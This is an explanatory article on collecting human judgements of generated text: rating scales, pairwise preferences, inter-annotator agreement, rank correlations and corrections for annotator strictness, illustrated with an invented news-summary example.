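# Collecting human judgements of generated text: ratings, pairwise preferences and the choice of what to label

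## What a human evaluation of generated text has to deliver

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what text-writing programs produce, usually to find out which program writes better. Researchers use it for summarizers, translation systems, chat assistants and story generators. The judges, called annotators, may be crowd workers, students, specialists in the subject or sometimes the researchers themselves. They have to read each text before judging it, and for a summary they have to read the original article too, so judgements are slow and expensive. This limits how many a study can collect. The limit, whether set in money, hours or number of answers, is called the annotation budget.

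A system is a model or program whose texts are being evaluated. An instance is one input, such as an article to summarize, together with the texts the systems generated for it. A judgement is one annotator's answer to one question about those texts.

### One article, three summaries

Take an invented news item:

> The town council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the public swimming pool from March to October. Engineers found cracks in the basin last autumn. Repairs will cost €2.3 million, and the regional government will pay half. Two swimming clubs will train in a neighbouring town until the pool reopens.

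Three systems summarize it:

> System A: The town's swimming pool will close from March to October while workers repair cracks in the basin. The region will pay half of the €2.3 million bill.
>
> System B: Council voted 7 to 4, pool closing March to October. Cracks in basin, engineers found autumn. Cost €2.3 million, region half. Two clubs training neighbouring town.
>
> System C: The town is closing its swimming pool for good after engineers found cracks in the basin, and two swimming clubs have lost their home.

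One way to judge these is to score each summary by itself. Such a score, on a scale and without a second text beside it, is an absolute rating. It often concerns a single named quality, or facet. An annotator who uses a scale from 1 to 5 might answer like this:

| System | Fluency | Coverage | Factual accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

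The other way is to show annotators two summaries of the same article and ask which is better. The answer is a pairwise preference, though some designs also allow a tie. Suppose three annotators compare every pair. They prefer A to B by two votes to one, A to C by three to none, and B to C by two to one. The only vote for C comes from an annotator who liked its smooth sentences and did not check them against the article. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so A has 5 out of 6, B has 3 out of 6 and C has 1 out of 6.

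Both methods rank the systems in the same order here, but they can disagree, partly because the mean in the table gives the facets equal weight and a person choosing between two texts may not. Unlike the votes, the ratings also show why C came last.

### A score, a winner or a ranking

An evaluator can want three different things from such judgements, and they differ a good deal in cost.

Some human evaluations have to deliver a trustworthy score for each text. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a 2026 paper on automated judging, used such scores for 300 responses that a small language model wrote to 100 questions. Nine people rated every response from 0 to 100, and the average of the nine ratings became its reference score. This took 2,700 judgements for a single model in three settings. When each text's score matters, an annotator's error on one text cannot cancel against an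 error on another, so every text needs several raters.

A team that only has to pick a system to deploy can tolerate noisier scores. It needs to know which system is best on average over many instances, because we can learn very little from one article about a swimming pool about how a summarizer handles court rulings or football. A system that beats each of the others head-to-head is called the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. System A is the Condorcet winner in the small example above.

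The most demanding result to establish about systems is a system-level ranking, a complete order from best to worst like that on a public leaderboard. To name the best of ten systems, the evaluator has to show that it beats the other nine, and most of those may be so far behind that a few dozen comparisons are enough to rule them out. A full ranking has to order all 45 pairs, including the close ones lower down. Finding out whether the sixth system beats the seventh may take more judgements than finding the winner did, although quite possibly nobody needs that result.

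### Do the annotators agree?

All three results rest on judgements by different people, so an evaluator has to ask how far those people give the same answer to the same question. This is inter-annotator agreement. The plain percentage of matching answers flatters the annotators: two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often match even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

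$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator answered at random but kept their own proportion of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators check 100 summaries for factual errors. They agree that 70 are clean and 10 are faulty, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator calling 10 of those clean. Their observed agreement is $p_o = 0.80$. Each annotator answered "clean" 80 times, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Kappa is then $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$. If each annotator had judged half of the summaries faulty, $p_e$ would be 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

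*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five people read published papers and answered a fixed list of questions about how each paper's researchers had run their human evaluation. On yes-or-no questions, three of the readers matched the consensus of the two lead authors 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Together, these figures imply that chance would have produced roughly 61% agreement. Elsewhere the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same exercise, so the exact values deserve little weight. By the customary labels, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

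Cohen's kappa compares two annotators at a time, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend to larger groups. In its basic form, kappa treats every mismatch alike. This suits yes-or-no questions and preferences but not a scale from 0 to 100, where scores of 71 and 72 would count as the same disagreement as scores of 5 and 95. For its nine raters, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* instead uses correlations between pairs of annotators and an intraclass correlation, which estimates how reliable the group's average rating is.

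As Mei and colleagues point out, real differences of taste and badly written instructions can both lower agreement, and only the second is a fault in the study. High agreement doesn't prove that the annotators are right either, because if they all skim, they may all miss that System C's text describes the pool as closed "for good".

### Do two rankings agree?

Evaluators also compare whole rankings, for example one from this month's articles with one from last month's, or one from people with one from a program. Two standard coefficients measure how closely the rankings agree, and both run from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (same order).

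Let people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, and let a cheaper method rank them B, A, C, D, E. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d$ between each system's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Systems A and B each move by one place and the rest keep their places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of systems. Nine of the ten pairs have the same order in both rankings and one does not, so $\tau = (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$.

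Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret, since a value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. Spearman's $\rho$ is more sensitive to a single system that lands far from its place. If the cheaper method produces B, C, A, D, E, system A has dropped from first to third and $\rho$ is 0.7. If it produces B, A, C, E, D, two neighbouring pairs have swapped and $\rho$ is 0.8. Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.6 in both cases.

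Neither coefficient shows where in the ranking an error occurs. Swapping the top two systems gives the same value as swapping the bottom two, but only the first swap puts the wrong system first. An evaluator who wants the best system should therefore check the top of the ranking directly rather than rely on a correlation of 0.9. A high correlation can also arise by chance when few systems are compared. Three systems have only six possible orders, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the human one exactly.

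### Why people are still asked

Automatic metrics and model judges are cheaper than human evaluation. An automatic metric is a program that scores a text, using methods that range from simple counts of shared words to trained models. A model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to rate or compare texts in place of a person. For long, free-form text, Mei and colleagues consider automatic metrics poor and say human evaluation is still the accepted standard.

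Human grading can add to what benchmark scores show, as it did in a recent test of AI models on office work, which was not limited to generating text. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines models' results on many benchmarks, and it also grades models by hand on tasks from its own work. In November 2026 it tested six models this way, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead the index.

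In an earlier round, in October, six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks, without human help and with about as much context as a new employee would receive (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and writing short research reports. The score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that the top score in that round, 65%, is still a failed task, because an employer would have sent the work back. They also describe an error of the kind that a careful reader finds, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low an output limit for the models it was testing. As a result, 22% of runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

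They suggest that benchmarks and real work diverge because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and calibrate difficulty against earlier models instead of people, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. These reasons seem plausible, and the November result fits them. But that result covers only one organisation's tasks, judged by that organisation's standards, and if it came from 11 tasks with one attempt each, as in October, luck could have affected it a lot.

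The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, also relies on human judgements. Evaluators compare each piece of AI work with the version a paid professional delivered and decide whether the AI work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passes on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Because one item in each pair is a human's work, these comparisons show whether even the best system is good enough, which a ranking of systems does not.

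Human ratings are now also needed to check model judges. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written surveys of scientific literature, relies on several model judges. To test them, two doctoral students and an experienced researcher rated 40 of the surveys. Average kappa was above 0.80 between people, between model judges, and between people and model judges. Agreement among people is the useful standard, since it would be odd to require a judge to agree with people more than they agree with each other. A check with 40 texts and three raters can support using those judges for those criteria on that kind of text, but probably not much beyond that.

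### What researchers currently do

Mei and colleagues give the fullest picture of current practice. They drew 356 papers from six computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, and analysed by hand the 284 that actually combined long-form generation with human evaluation. They excluded machine translation. Dialogue was the most common task (40 papers), followed by summarization and safety testing (26 each). The shares below overlap because some studies use more than one format.

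| Question format | What the annotator does | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Answers yes or no, correct or incorrect | 26% |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two texts | 22% |
| Likert scale | Picks a labelled step, such as "poor" to "excellent" | 22% |
| Numeric scale | Gives a number without verbal labels | 21% |
| Categorization | Assigns a label, such as a type of error | 13% |
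| Ranking | Puts several texts in order | 3% |

Two rarer formats are best-worst scaling, where the annotator marks the best and worst texts in a small set, and magnitude estimation, where the annotator judges a text's quality as a ratio to that of a reference text. Both appear in the coding guide of *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of evaluation from 2020 to 2025.

Among the papers that give the numbers, the median study has 170 annotated samples and three annotators. The samples range from 10 to 23,040. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size, and nothing in them suggests that researchers based these sizes on the question they wanted to answer. Fewer than one in ten gave a standard error or confidence interval for the human results. 46% reported how well their annotators agreed,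 and about half included the annotation guidelines. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a point, however brief, but the median paper still covered only 7 of their 20 points. Some teams surely wrote guidelines and left them out for lack of space, but the effect on readers is much the same. When a table ranks System A above System B, readers cannot tell whether another batch of articles would reverse the order.

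Meanwhile, evaluation is shifting towards machines. At EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, 55% of long-form generation papers included human evaluation in 2023 (196 of 355) and 41% did in 2025 (376 of 912), according to a count by language models. Half of the papers in the hand-read sample used model judges. The share of papers in which people and model judges assessed the same facets rose from 4% at EMNLP 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues read this as a rise, but part of the swing may be labelling error, because the language model that labelled the papers matched the human readers only 76% of the time on that question.

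Only about 30% of the hand-read papers explain how the researchers handled disagreement between annotators. Of those, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the judgements, and 17% had annotators discuss them until they reached a consensus. The method affects what information the results keep. In the swimming-pool example, a majority vote records that B beats C but leaves out the annotator's preference for C, and with it the hint that some readers prefer a smooth false summary to a clumsy true one.

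## Rating one text at a time on separate qualities

Rating qualities separately shows where a text succeeds and where it fails. An annotator who gives a text 5 for fluency and 1 for factual accuracy has recorded that it reads well but is wrong. To collect such ratings, an evaluator chooses and defines the qualities, picks a scale, explains what its points mean, tries the questions out on a few texts, and averages the scores. Each step can distort the resulting ranking of systems, and statistical methods can correct only some of the distortion afterwards.

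### Choosing and defining the facets

The qualities rated should depend on how readers will use the texts. Someone who acts on a summary without opening the article needs it to be accurate, but a missing detail matters less if the summary only helps them decide whether to open the article. Coverage and accuracy also take longer to judge than fluency or repetition, because annotators have to read the article as well as the summary.

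Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations from summarization papers published from 2017 to 2019. Content was rated in 65 of them, fluency in 34, and faithfulness to the article in only 8, which seems low because a fluent summary can easily be false. They left fluency out of their own experiments because recent summarizers were so fluent that rating it hardly distinguished them. When every system gets the same high score on a quality, the scores don't help rank the systems, though they may still reassure a buyer.

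Two facets can also measure nearly the same thing. Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein (2020), in *A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions*, had 26 trained annotators rate summaries on 11 facets. They defined structure by whether the flow of information is easy to follow, and coherence by whether it is logical. Ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.71, and annotators felt least confident about these facets. Avoidance of repetition was much more independent, with a correlation of 0.08 with coherence and at most 0.32 with any other facet.

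Before collecting data, an evaluator can check that two facets are distinct by looking for a text that should score high on one and low on the other. System B has high coverage and low fluency, and System C has high fluency and low accuracy, so the facets in each pair are distinct. It is much harder to write a summary with good structure and bad coherence under the definitions above, and an evaluator who can't do it should probably merge the two. The definitions also have to specify which facets each error affects. If "for good" lowers System C's accuracy, the guidelines should specify whether it also lowers coverage.

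### Choosing a scale

A scale with five labelled points is quick to explain, and annotators can remember what each point means. But it is coarse, so two texts that an annotator finds slightly different often get the same number. Adding points does not always help. Steen and Markert used a seven-point scale for repetition, and most ratings were still a 7 because most of the summaries contained no repetition.

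The number of points on a rating scale should match how finely people perceive the quality being rated. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), in which five annotators rate each chat turn, kept five points for similarity of content but cut similarity of style to three, because people in a pilot found the five-point version more confusing. It made reasonableness a yes-or-no question because the researchers concluded that people mostly see a reply as either reasonable or not.

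The other extreme is a slider from 0 to 100. WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, began with five-point scales for meaning and fluency, moved to rankings, on which annotators agreed better, and adopted the slider in 2017. The slider can record small differences, but *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) found that many annotators do not use it that way. The paper examined sets of about 100 translated segments, mostly single sentences, that every annotator for a language pair had scored in the same order. One annotator gave every segment a score between 83 and 87. Another placed 98 of 100 scores in three narrow clusters near 33, 67 and 100, where the slider had tick marks. In earlier years, when the slider had five tick marks instead of seven, annotators of this kind clustered their scores around those five.

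Some annotators may treat a 0–100 scale as a seven-point scale, while others make much finer distinctions. The range of a scale and how finely it is divided are separate choices. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated texts on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 under the same criteria, and could give fractional scores on all three. Model judges matched the human ratings best on the 0–5 scale. This is a reason to consider that scale when a model judge will later take over, but it isn't evidence that people rate more accurately on it.

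In magnitude estimation, annotators score each text as a ratio to a reference text, with no upper limit. If the reference is set at 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200. This avoids crowding at the top of the scale and gives all annotators one point in common. But it is hard to say what "twice as coherent" means, and one common point is not enough to make two annotators' scores comparable, for reasons explained below in the discussion of averaging.

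### Anchoring the points and running a pilot

An anchor is a description or example that fixes what a scale point means. For coverage of the swimming-pool article, the guidelines could show System B as a 5 and System A as a 3, because A leaves out the vote and the clubs. Because System B is clumsily written, using it as the example of a 5 also teaches annotators to ignore grammar when they rate coverage.

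Scale anchors that combine several qualities can be hard to apply. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a translation scale from 0 to 6, where 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, and 4 means most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes. A text with all the meaning but bad grammar fits neither description, so each annotator has to decide how much weight to give grammar.

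Some evidence suggests that better anchors reduce disagreement. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) revised an existing 0–100 protocol for rating translations. They replaced the free slider with steps of 5 and described five bands by how much editing a translation needs. A score of 65–80, for example, means light proofreading. They also added a tutorial, clearer guidelines and colours. With four translation systems, the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, while the time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. They also say the new version ranks systems more stably, but their figures are practically equal (0.964 before and 0.962 after). Because they made all these changes at once, the anchors may account for all of the gain or only a small part.

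Researchers run a pilot before the main study, using texts that will not count towards the results. For *EduIllustrate* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written explanations with diagrams, 20 raters discussed borderline cases and then scored five spare explanations on a three-level scale. Formal scoring began only once Krippendorff's alpha across all seven facets had passed 0.60. A single figure for seven facets could hide a facet that nobody understood, so it is safer to compute agreement for each one. Pilots also reveal missing options. After their pilot, Freitag and colleagues added a label for translations too garbled for annotators to identify individual errors.

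### Counting small units instead

An evaluator can also ask annotators many small questions instead of "how good is this?" and compute the score from their answers. To score coverage, annotators check the summary for content units, which are single facts it could contain. The swimming-pool article has about six: the 7–4 vote, the closure from March to October, the cracks, the cost, the region's half share, and the clubs' move to a neighbouring town. System A's summary contains four of these, B's contains all six, and C's contains only the cracks. Two annotators who disagree on whether A deserves a 3 or a 4 will probably agree that it contains four of the units.

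The Pyramid method, an established version of this idea, weights each unit by the number of human-written reference summaries that contain it. People have to write and match the units for every article, which Mieskes and colleagues call time-consuming. The count also covers only one quality. It does not measure System B's grammar, and System C's false claim that the pool is closing for good gets the same score as leaving out the dates would.

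In translation, annotators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) instead highlight each error and label its type and severity. Freitag and colleagues count 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a segment that is not a translation, with at most five errors per segment. Two major errors and one minor error give a penalty of 11. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. This does not show that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

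"Experts, Errors, and Context" re-evaluated ten sets of translations, some of them by humans, in each of two language pairs. Professional translators who marked errors using MQM ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while WMT's original evaluation had placed one human translation tenth and another ninth. Other professionals who rated the same translations from 0 to 6 produced almost the same order as MQM, with one swap of neighbours in one language pair and one tie in the other. Crowd workers using the 0–6 scale did not reproduce that order, and their system averages for English to German ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. The choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the form of the question.

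A sum of penalties also grows with the length of the text. If a passage with a penalty of 10 appears twice, the total becomes 20 although the quality is the same. To avoid this, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, had annotators mark major and minor errors without naming their type, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and did not need MQM training, which can double the hourly rate. On 78 pairs of systems, this method and a fresh round of MQM each agreed with WMT's earlier MQM results 94.9% of the time. Scores computed from the marks alone agreed less well than the annotators' own scores, so the marks seem most useful as preparation for a judgement.

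### What an average takes for granted

Evaluators usually finish by averaging each system's scores over all texts and annotators. This is valid only under conditions they rarely check, one of which is that the steps of the scale are equally large. Suppose an annotator gives System X's two texts 3 and 3, and System Y's 2 and 4. Both systems average 3. But if the annotator sees the step from 2 to 3 as the difference between useless and usable, and the step from 3 to 4 as a minor improvement, they prefer X. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated such scales as if the steps were equal, and only one gave a reason.

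They also show that averages can put two systems in the wrong order even when the steps are equal. Let $u$ be the exact value an annotator sees in a text, which economists call its utility, and let the annotator report it rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds $r = \lceil u \rceil - u$, so a system's average rating is its average utility plus its average rounding error. For systems X and Y, with bars for averages and $R$ for ratings:

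$$\bar R_X - \bar R_Y = (\bar u_X - \bar u_Y) - (\bar r_Y - \bar r_X)$$

If X is better, the first bracket is positive. The ratings still favour Y if the second bracket is larger, meaning that rounding helps Y by more than X's lead.

| | Utilities | Average utility | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | always 3.0 | 3.0 | always 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.1 and 3.1, equally often | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

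X is better by 0.4, but rounding adds 0.9 to each of Y's texts and nothing to X's, so Y's average rating is 0.5 higher. More annotators of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also reverse the order. If X's texts are all worth 2.4, and half of Y's are worth 1.6 and half 2.6, X is better by 0.3 but gets an average rating of 2 against Y's 2.5.

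It is unclear how often this happens in real studies. The rounding error is less than one scale point, so rounding can reverse the order of two systems only if they are less than one point apart. Gaps that small are common enough when a new system slightly improves on an old one. But when the quality of the texts varies over several scale points, both systems should gain about the same from rounding, so most of the effect should cancel. The example works only because X's texts all fall exactly on a scale point. In an experiment by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, five-point ratings of stories recovered only two of the five results they expected, but the experiment doesn't isolate rounding as the cause.

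They advise using a continuous scale, on which rounding can hide a difference of at most one point in 100. This only works if annotators use the values between the tick marks, and those who keep to the tick marks round to steps of about 17 points. The 5-point steps used by Zouhar and colleagues look like a reasonable compromise, although neighbouring systems in their study are often less than 5 points apart.

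The other condition concerns the ends of the scale. If one annotator scores everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, the same number means different things to them. If one uses 20 points of the scale and another uses 80, the second has far more influence on the average. Building on earlier work in economics, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that besides sharing a scale, annotators must agree on which outcomes are the best and worst possible and give those outcomes the same top and bottom values. In translation, an evaluator can come close to this by showing every annotator a correct and a useless translation of the source. No such best text exists for stories, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prefer to ask annotators about whole systems. Magnitude estimation doesn't fully meet the condition either, because its single reference text fixes only one point on each annotator's scale,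 and two are needed to fix both position and spread.

### Strict and lenient annotators

The common remedy for differences in strictness is to standardize each annotator's scores. From a score $x$, the evaluator subtracts that annotator's mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, expresses each rating as the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's own average. It does this separately for each facet, because someone can be strict about grammar but generous about content.

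Suppose a strict and a lenient annotator both find System X 10 points better than System Y, but rate different numbers of texts from each:

| Annotator | Texts rated | Score for X | Score for Y | Standardized X | Standardized Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of X, 1 of Y | 50 | 40 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Lenient | 1 of X, 3 of Y | 90 | 80 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Y's raw average is higher than X's, 70 compared with 60, because the lenient annotator happened to rate most of Y's texts. After standardization, X averages 0.87 and Y averages −0.87, which correctly ranks X above Y.

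If the strict annotator rates only X and the lenient one rates only Y, the two systems will tie after standardizing however different they are, because each annotator's standardized scores average zero. Standardizing removes any difference between annotators' averages, even if one average is higher because that annotator received better texts. It also doesn't change the shape of an annotator's scores, so any clusters or unequal steps remain. It can't help when annotators disagree about which texts are better, which may be the larger problem. Among the English–Japanese annotators Knowles and Lo studied, the median rank correlation between two people scoring the same segments was only 0.25.

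The choice of scores used to compute the mean also matters. WMT has sometimes standardized each batch of 100 to 200 segments separately, so the same annotator's 70 can become a high score in a weak batch and a low one in a strong batch. Knowles and Lo recommend having every annotator rate the same calibration set and computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from that set alone, so that differences in $\mu$ come from the annotators rather than the texts. This adds little work if eight annotators each rate a median of 18 further batches, as happened for English to Chinese, but it is harder to justify for English to Japanese, where 17 annotators rated a median of four.

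Assigning texts to raters more carefully can prevent much of the problem. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated studies from nearly 140,000 MQM annotations by professional translators, some of whom clearly graded more harshly than others. They measured the probability that a repeated study would confirm the direction of every significant difference in the original. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled that probability for English to German, compared with unrestricted assignment. With this grouping, standardizing scores usually helped only modestly. It helped much more in studies that lacked the grouping or in which a few raters did most of the rating.

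Steen and Markert report average ratings, but to test which differences between systems are significant they fit a statistical model to the individual ratings. In simplified notation, the probability that annotator $a$ gives system $s$ a rating of $c$ or lower on document $d$ is:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y \le c) = \mu_c - (\beta_s + u_{a,s} + v_{d,s})$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the threshold between rating $c$ and the next one, $\beta_s$ is the quality of the system, $u_{a,s}$ allows for the annotator's harshness and taste, and $v_{d,s}$ allows for the document. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between ratings need not be equal. But it assumes the thresholds are spaced the same way for every annotator, so it still fits badly for an annotator who only uses the ends of the scale.

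### Drift, order and spillover

An annotator's standards can also change during the work. Kocmi and colleagues asked the same people to annotate the same documents again after two months. The linear correlation between a person's old and new scores was 0.40 with their method and 0.19 with MQM, although a rank-based measure was higher for MQM (0.21 against 0.15). Only about 30% of the errors the MQM annotators marked overlapped with their own earlier marks. Counting errors does not remove differences in strictness either, since the two MQM campaigns on these translations found 0.53 and 3.37 errors per segment.

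Annotators also get faster, by about 0.2 seconds with each further segment in that study. This could be due to practice or growing carelessness. Evaluators can't tell which from speed alone, but they can by including repeated texts or deliberately damaged copies. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, and their annotators scored the original above the damaged copy 86% of the time.

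A text's score also depends on the texts shown before or beside it. Knowles and Lo found that a sentence got slightly lower scores when the annotator had just read damaged translations of the sentences before it. Zouhar and colleagues also let annotators see up to four translations at once while scoring each on the absolute scale. Scores dropped by about 0.5 points when a stronger system's translation was on the screen. That drop is tiny compared with the disagreement between people, but larger than the gaps between some systems ranked next to each other in their results. Showing the systems in random order and combination spreads the effect over all of them.

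Spillover happens when an annotator's impression of one facet affects their rating of another, as when they mark a clumsy text down for accuracy too. Correlated ratings can be a sign of spillover, but badly written texts may really contain more factual errors, so planting an error is a better test. If an evaluator changes only the dates in System A's summary and its fluency ratings fall, the annotators are letting accuracy affect their fluency ratings. Steen and Markert ran coherence and repetition as separate tasks, which at least keeps the two questions off the same page but requires a second reading.

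### What ratings provide that a winner does not

Rating each quality separately helps developers find out what to fix. In the study by Mieskes and colleagues, one summarizer was best overall, but another was best at avoiding repetition, which a single overall preference would not have shown. The second system skips sentences too similar to those it has already picked, so developers could try adding that feature to the first.

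Ratings can also show whether a text is good enough to use, which a ranking can't, since even the best of three systems may be unusable. An average score has a practical meaning if the scale's anchors describe how much editing a text needs. In the larger study by Zouhar and colleagues, the weakest system averaged 58.0 when annotators saw one translation at a time, in the band for texts that need substantial revision. The same system averaged 68.7 when annotators saw two translations per screen, in the band for light proofreading, though the order of the systems hardly changed. An evaluator who sets a pass mark should therefore keep the whole set-up fixed, and probably include a few texts of known quality as a check.

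When annotators rate one text at a time, the number of judgements grows linearly with the number of systems. For each instance and facet, an annotator makes ten ratings to cover ten systems, but would need 45 comparisons to cover every pair. An eleventh system adds one rating or ten comparisons. Mieskes and colleagues used both methods on seven systems and 49 topics. They collected about 14,000 ratings on 11 facets and 43,218 comparisons on six, partly because more people judged each comparison than each text. Adding a system later takes more ratings if the original annotators have left, because the new ones must also rate some of the old texts before anyone can tell a better system from a more lenient annotator.

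## Asking which of two texts is better

A strict annotator and a lenient one may score the same summary differently but can still agree that it is better than another. Pairwise comparisons therefore need no correction for strictness. They also avoid the rounding that can reverse two systems' average ratings, since an annotator can choose between two texts that would both get a 4. The result still depends on how the evaluator words the question and counts the votes.

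### Wording the question

An annotator who is asked only "Which summary is better?" has to guess what the summary is for. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, had people rank three systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles under several instructions. When people ranked by preference, StableLM, an open model, beat GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons. When they were asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, StableLM won 76%. That reversal is far too large to be chance, though a much smaller one between StableLM and another open model (54% to 47%) could be. An evaluator who knows how readers will use the summaries should therefore state that use in the question.

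Small changes in wording may matter too. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, a method for comparing chatbots, annotators see two whole conversations side by side and answer a question about one speaker in each. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tried 13 wordings before using the method. Agreement was 69.6% when annotators were asked which speaker was more boring, and 86.7% when they were told to assume that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to name the more interesting one. But each figure comes from about 20 answers about a single pair of conversations, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. The pair was also easy to judge, since one speaker was a human and the other a weak, repetitive chatbot. Testing wordings in a pilot still seems worthwhile, preferably on a few dozen pairs that include some close ones.

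Some researchers deliberately leave "better" undefined. For *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), annotators chose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web, because the researchers did not want to impose their own idea of quality. This approach suits a product for the general public, but the choices don't show why a system won, so the annotators also had to write down their reasons.

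### Overall preference or one facet at a time

An evaluator can also ask which text is better on one facet. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), six annotators compared the same 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by a GPT-3 model, and judged both which contained more facts and which was better overall. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for the question about facts and 0.07, barely above chance, for the overall question. The overall votes split evenly between the writers and the model, but individual annotators leaned in different directions, so the low agreement probably reflects differences in taste more than carelessness.

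The researchers had also planned to ask about coherence and relevance, but dropped both after a pilot in which annotators could not separate them from overall preference. Comparisons on one facet seem to work best when annotators can check the facet in the text, as they can with the number of facts. For a vaguer facet, annotators may just be answering the overall question again. Facet questions alone also can't rank two systems if one wins on fluency and the other on coverage. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise asking for an overall preference as well, so that annotators weigh the facets themselves.

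### Ties

Allowing ties lets annotators report that they see no difference, but it also lets them avoid hard comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did not let annotators call two chatbot answers equal, so that they would look closely at small differences. Annotators could still choose "neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. When two texts are equally good, a forced choice is close to random, which pulls the win rate towards 50% without favouring either system.

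When the evaluator allows ties, the win rate depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose system A wins 40 comparisons, system B wins 30, and 30 are ties. A's win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win for each system, 57% if the evaluator drops the ties, and 40% if only outright wins count.

Draws can also depend more on the question than on how similar the two systems are in quality. In Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, 30–40% of votes are draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. How close the two chatbots were in the rankings made little difference. When the researchers ignored draws while updating the rankings, their predictions of later votes (draws included)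 improved by 1–3% in relative terms. The gain is small and the difficulty labels came from a language model, but the explanation is plausible, because a strong and a weak chatbot may both answer an easy question correctly. Similarly, summaries from a strong and a weak system could draw if the article has one obvious main point.

### Strength of preference

A plain vote counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. Wang and colleagues recorded the difference with three levels: slightly better, better and much better. As with ratings, the levels need anchors. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve "much better" for cases where, for example, one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.

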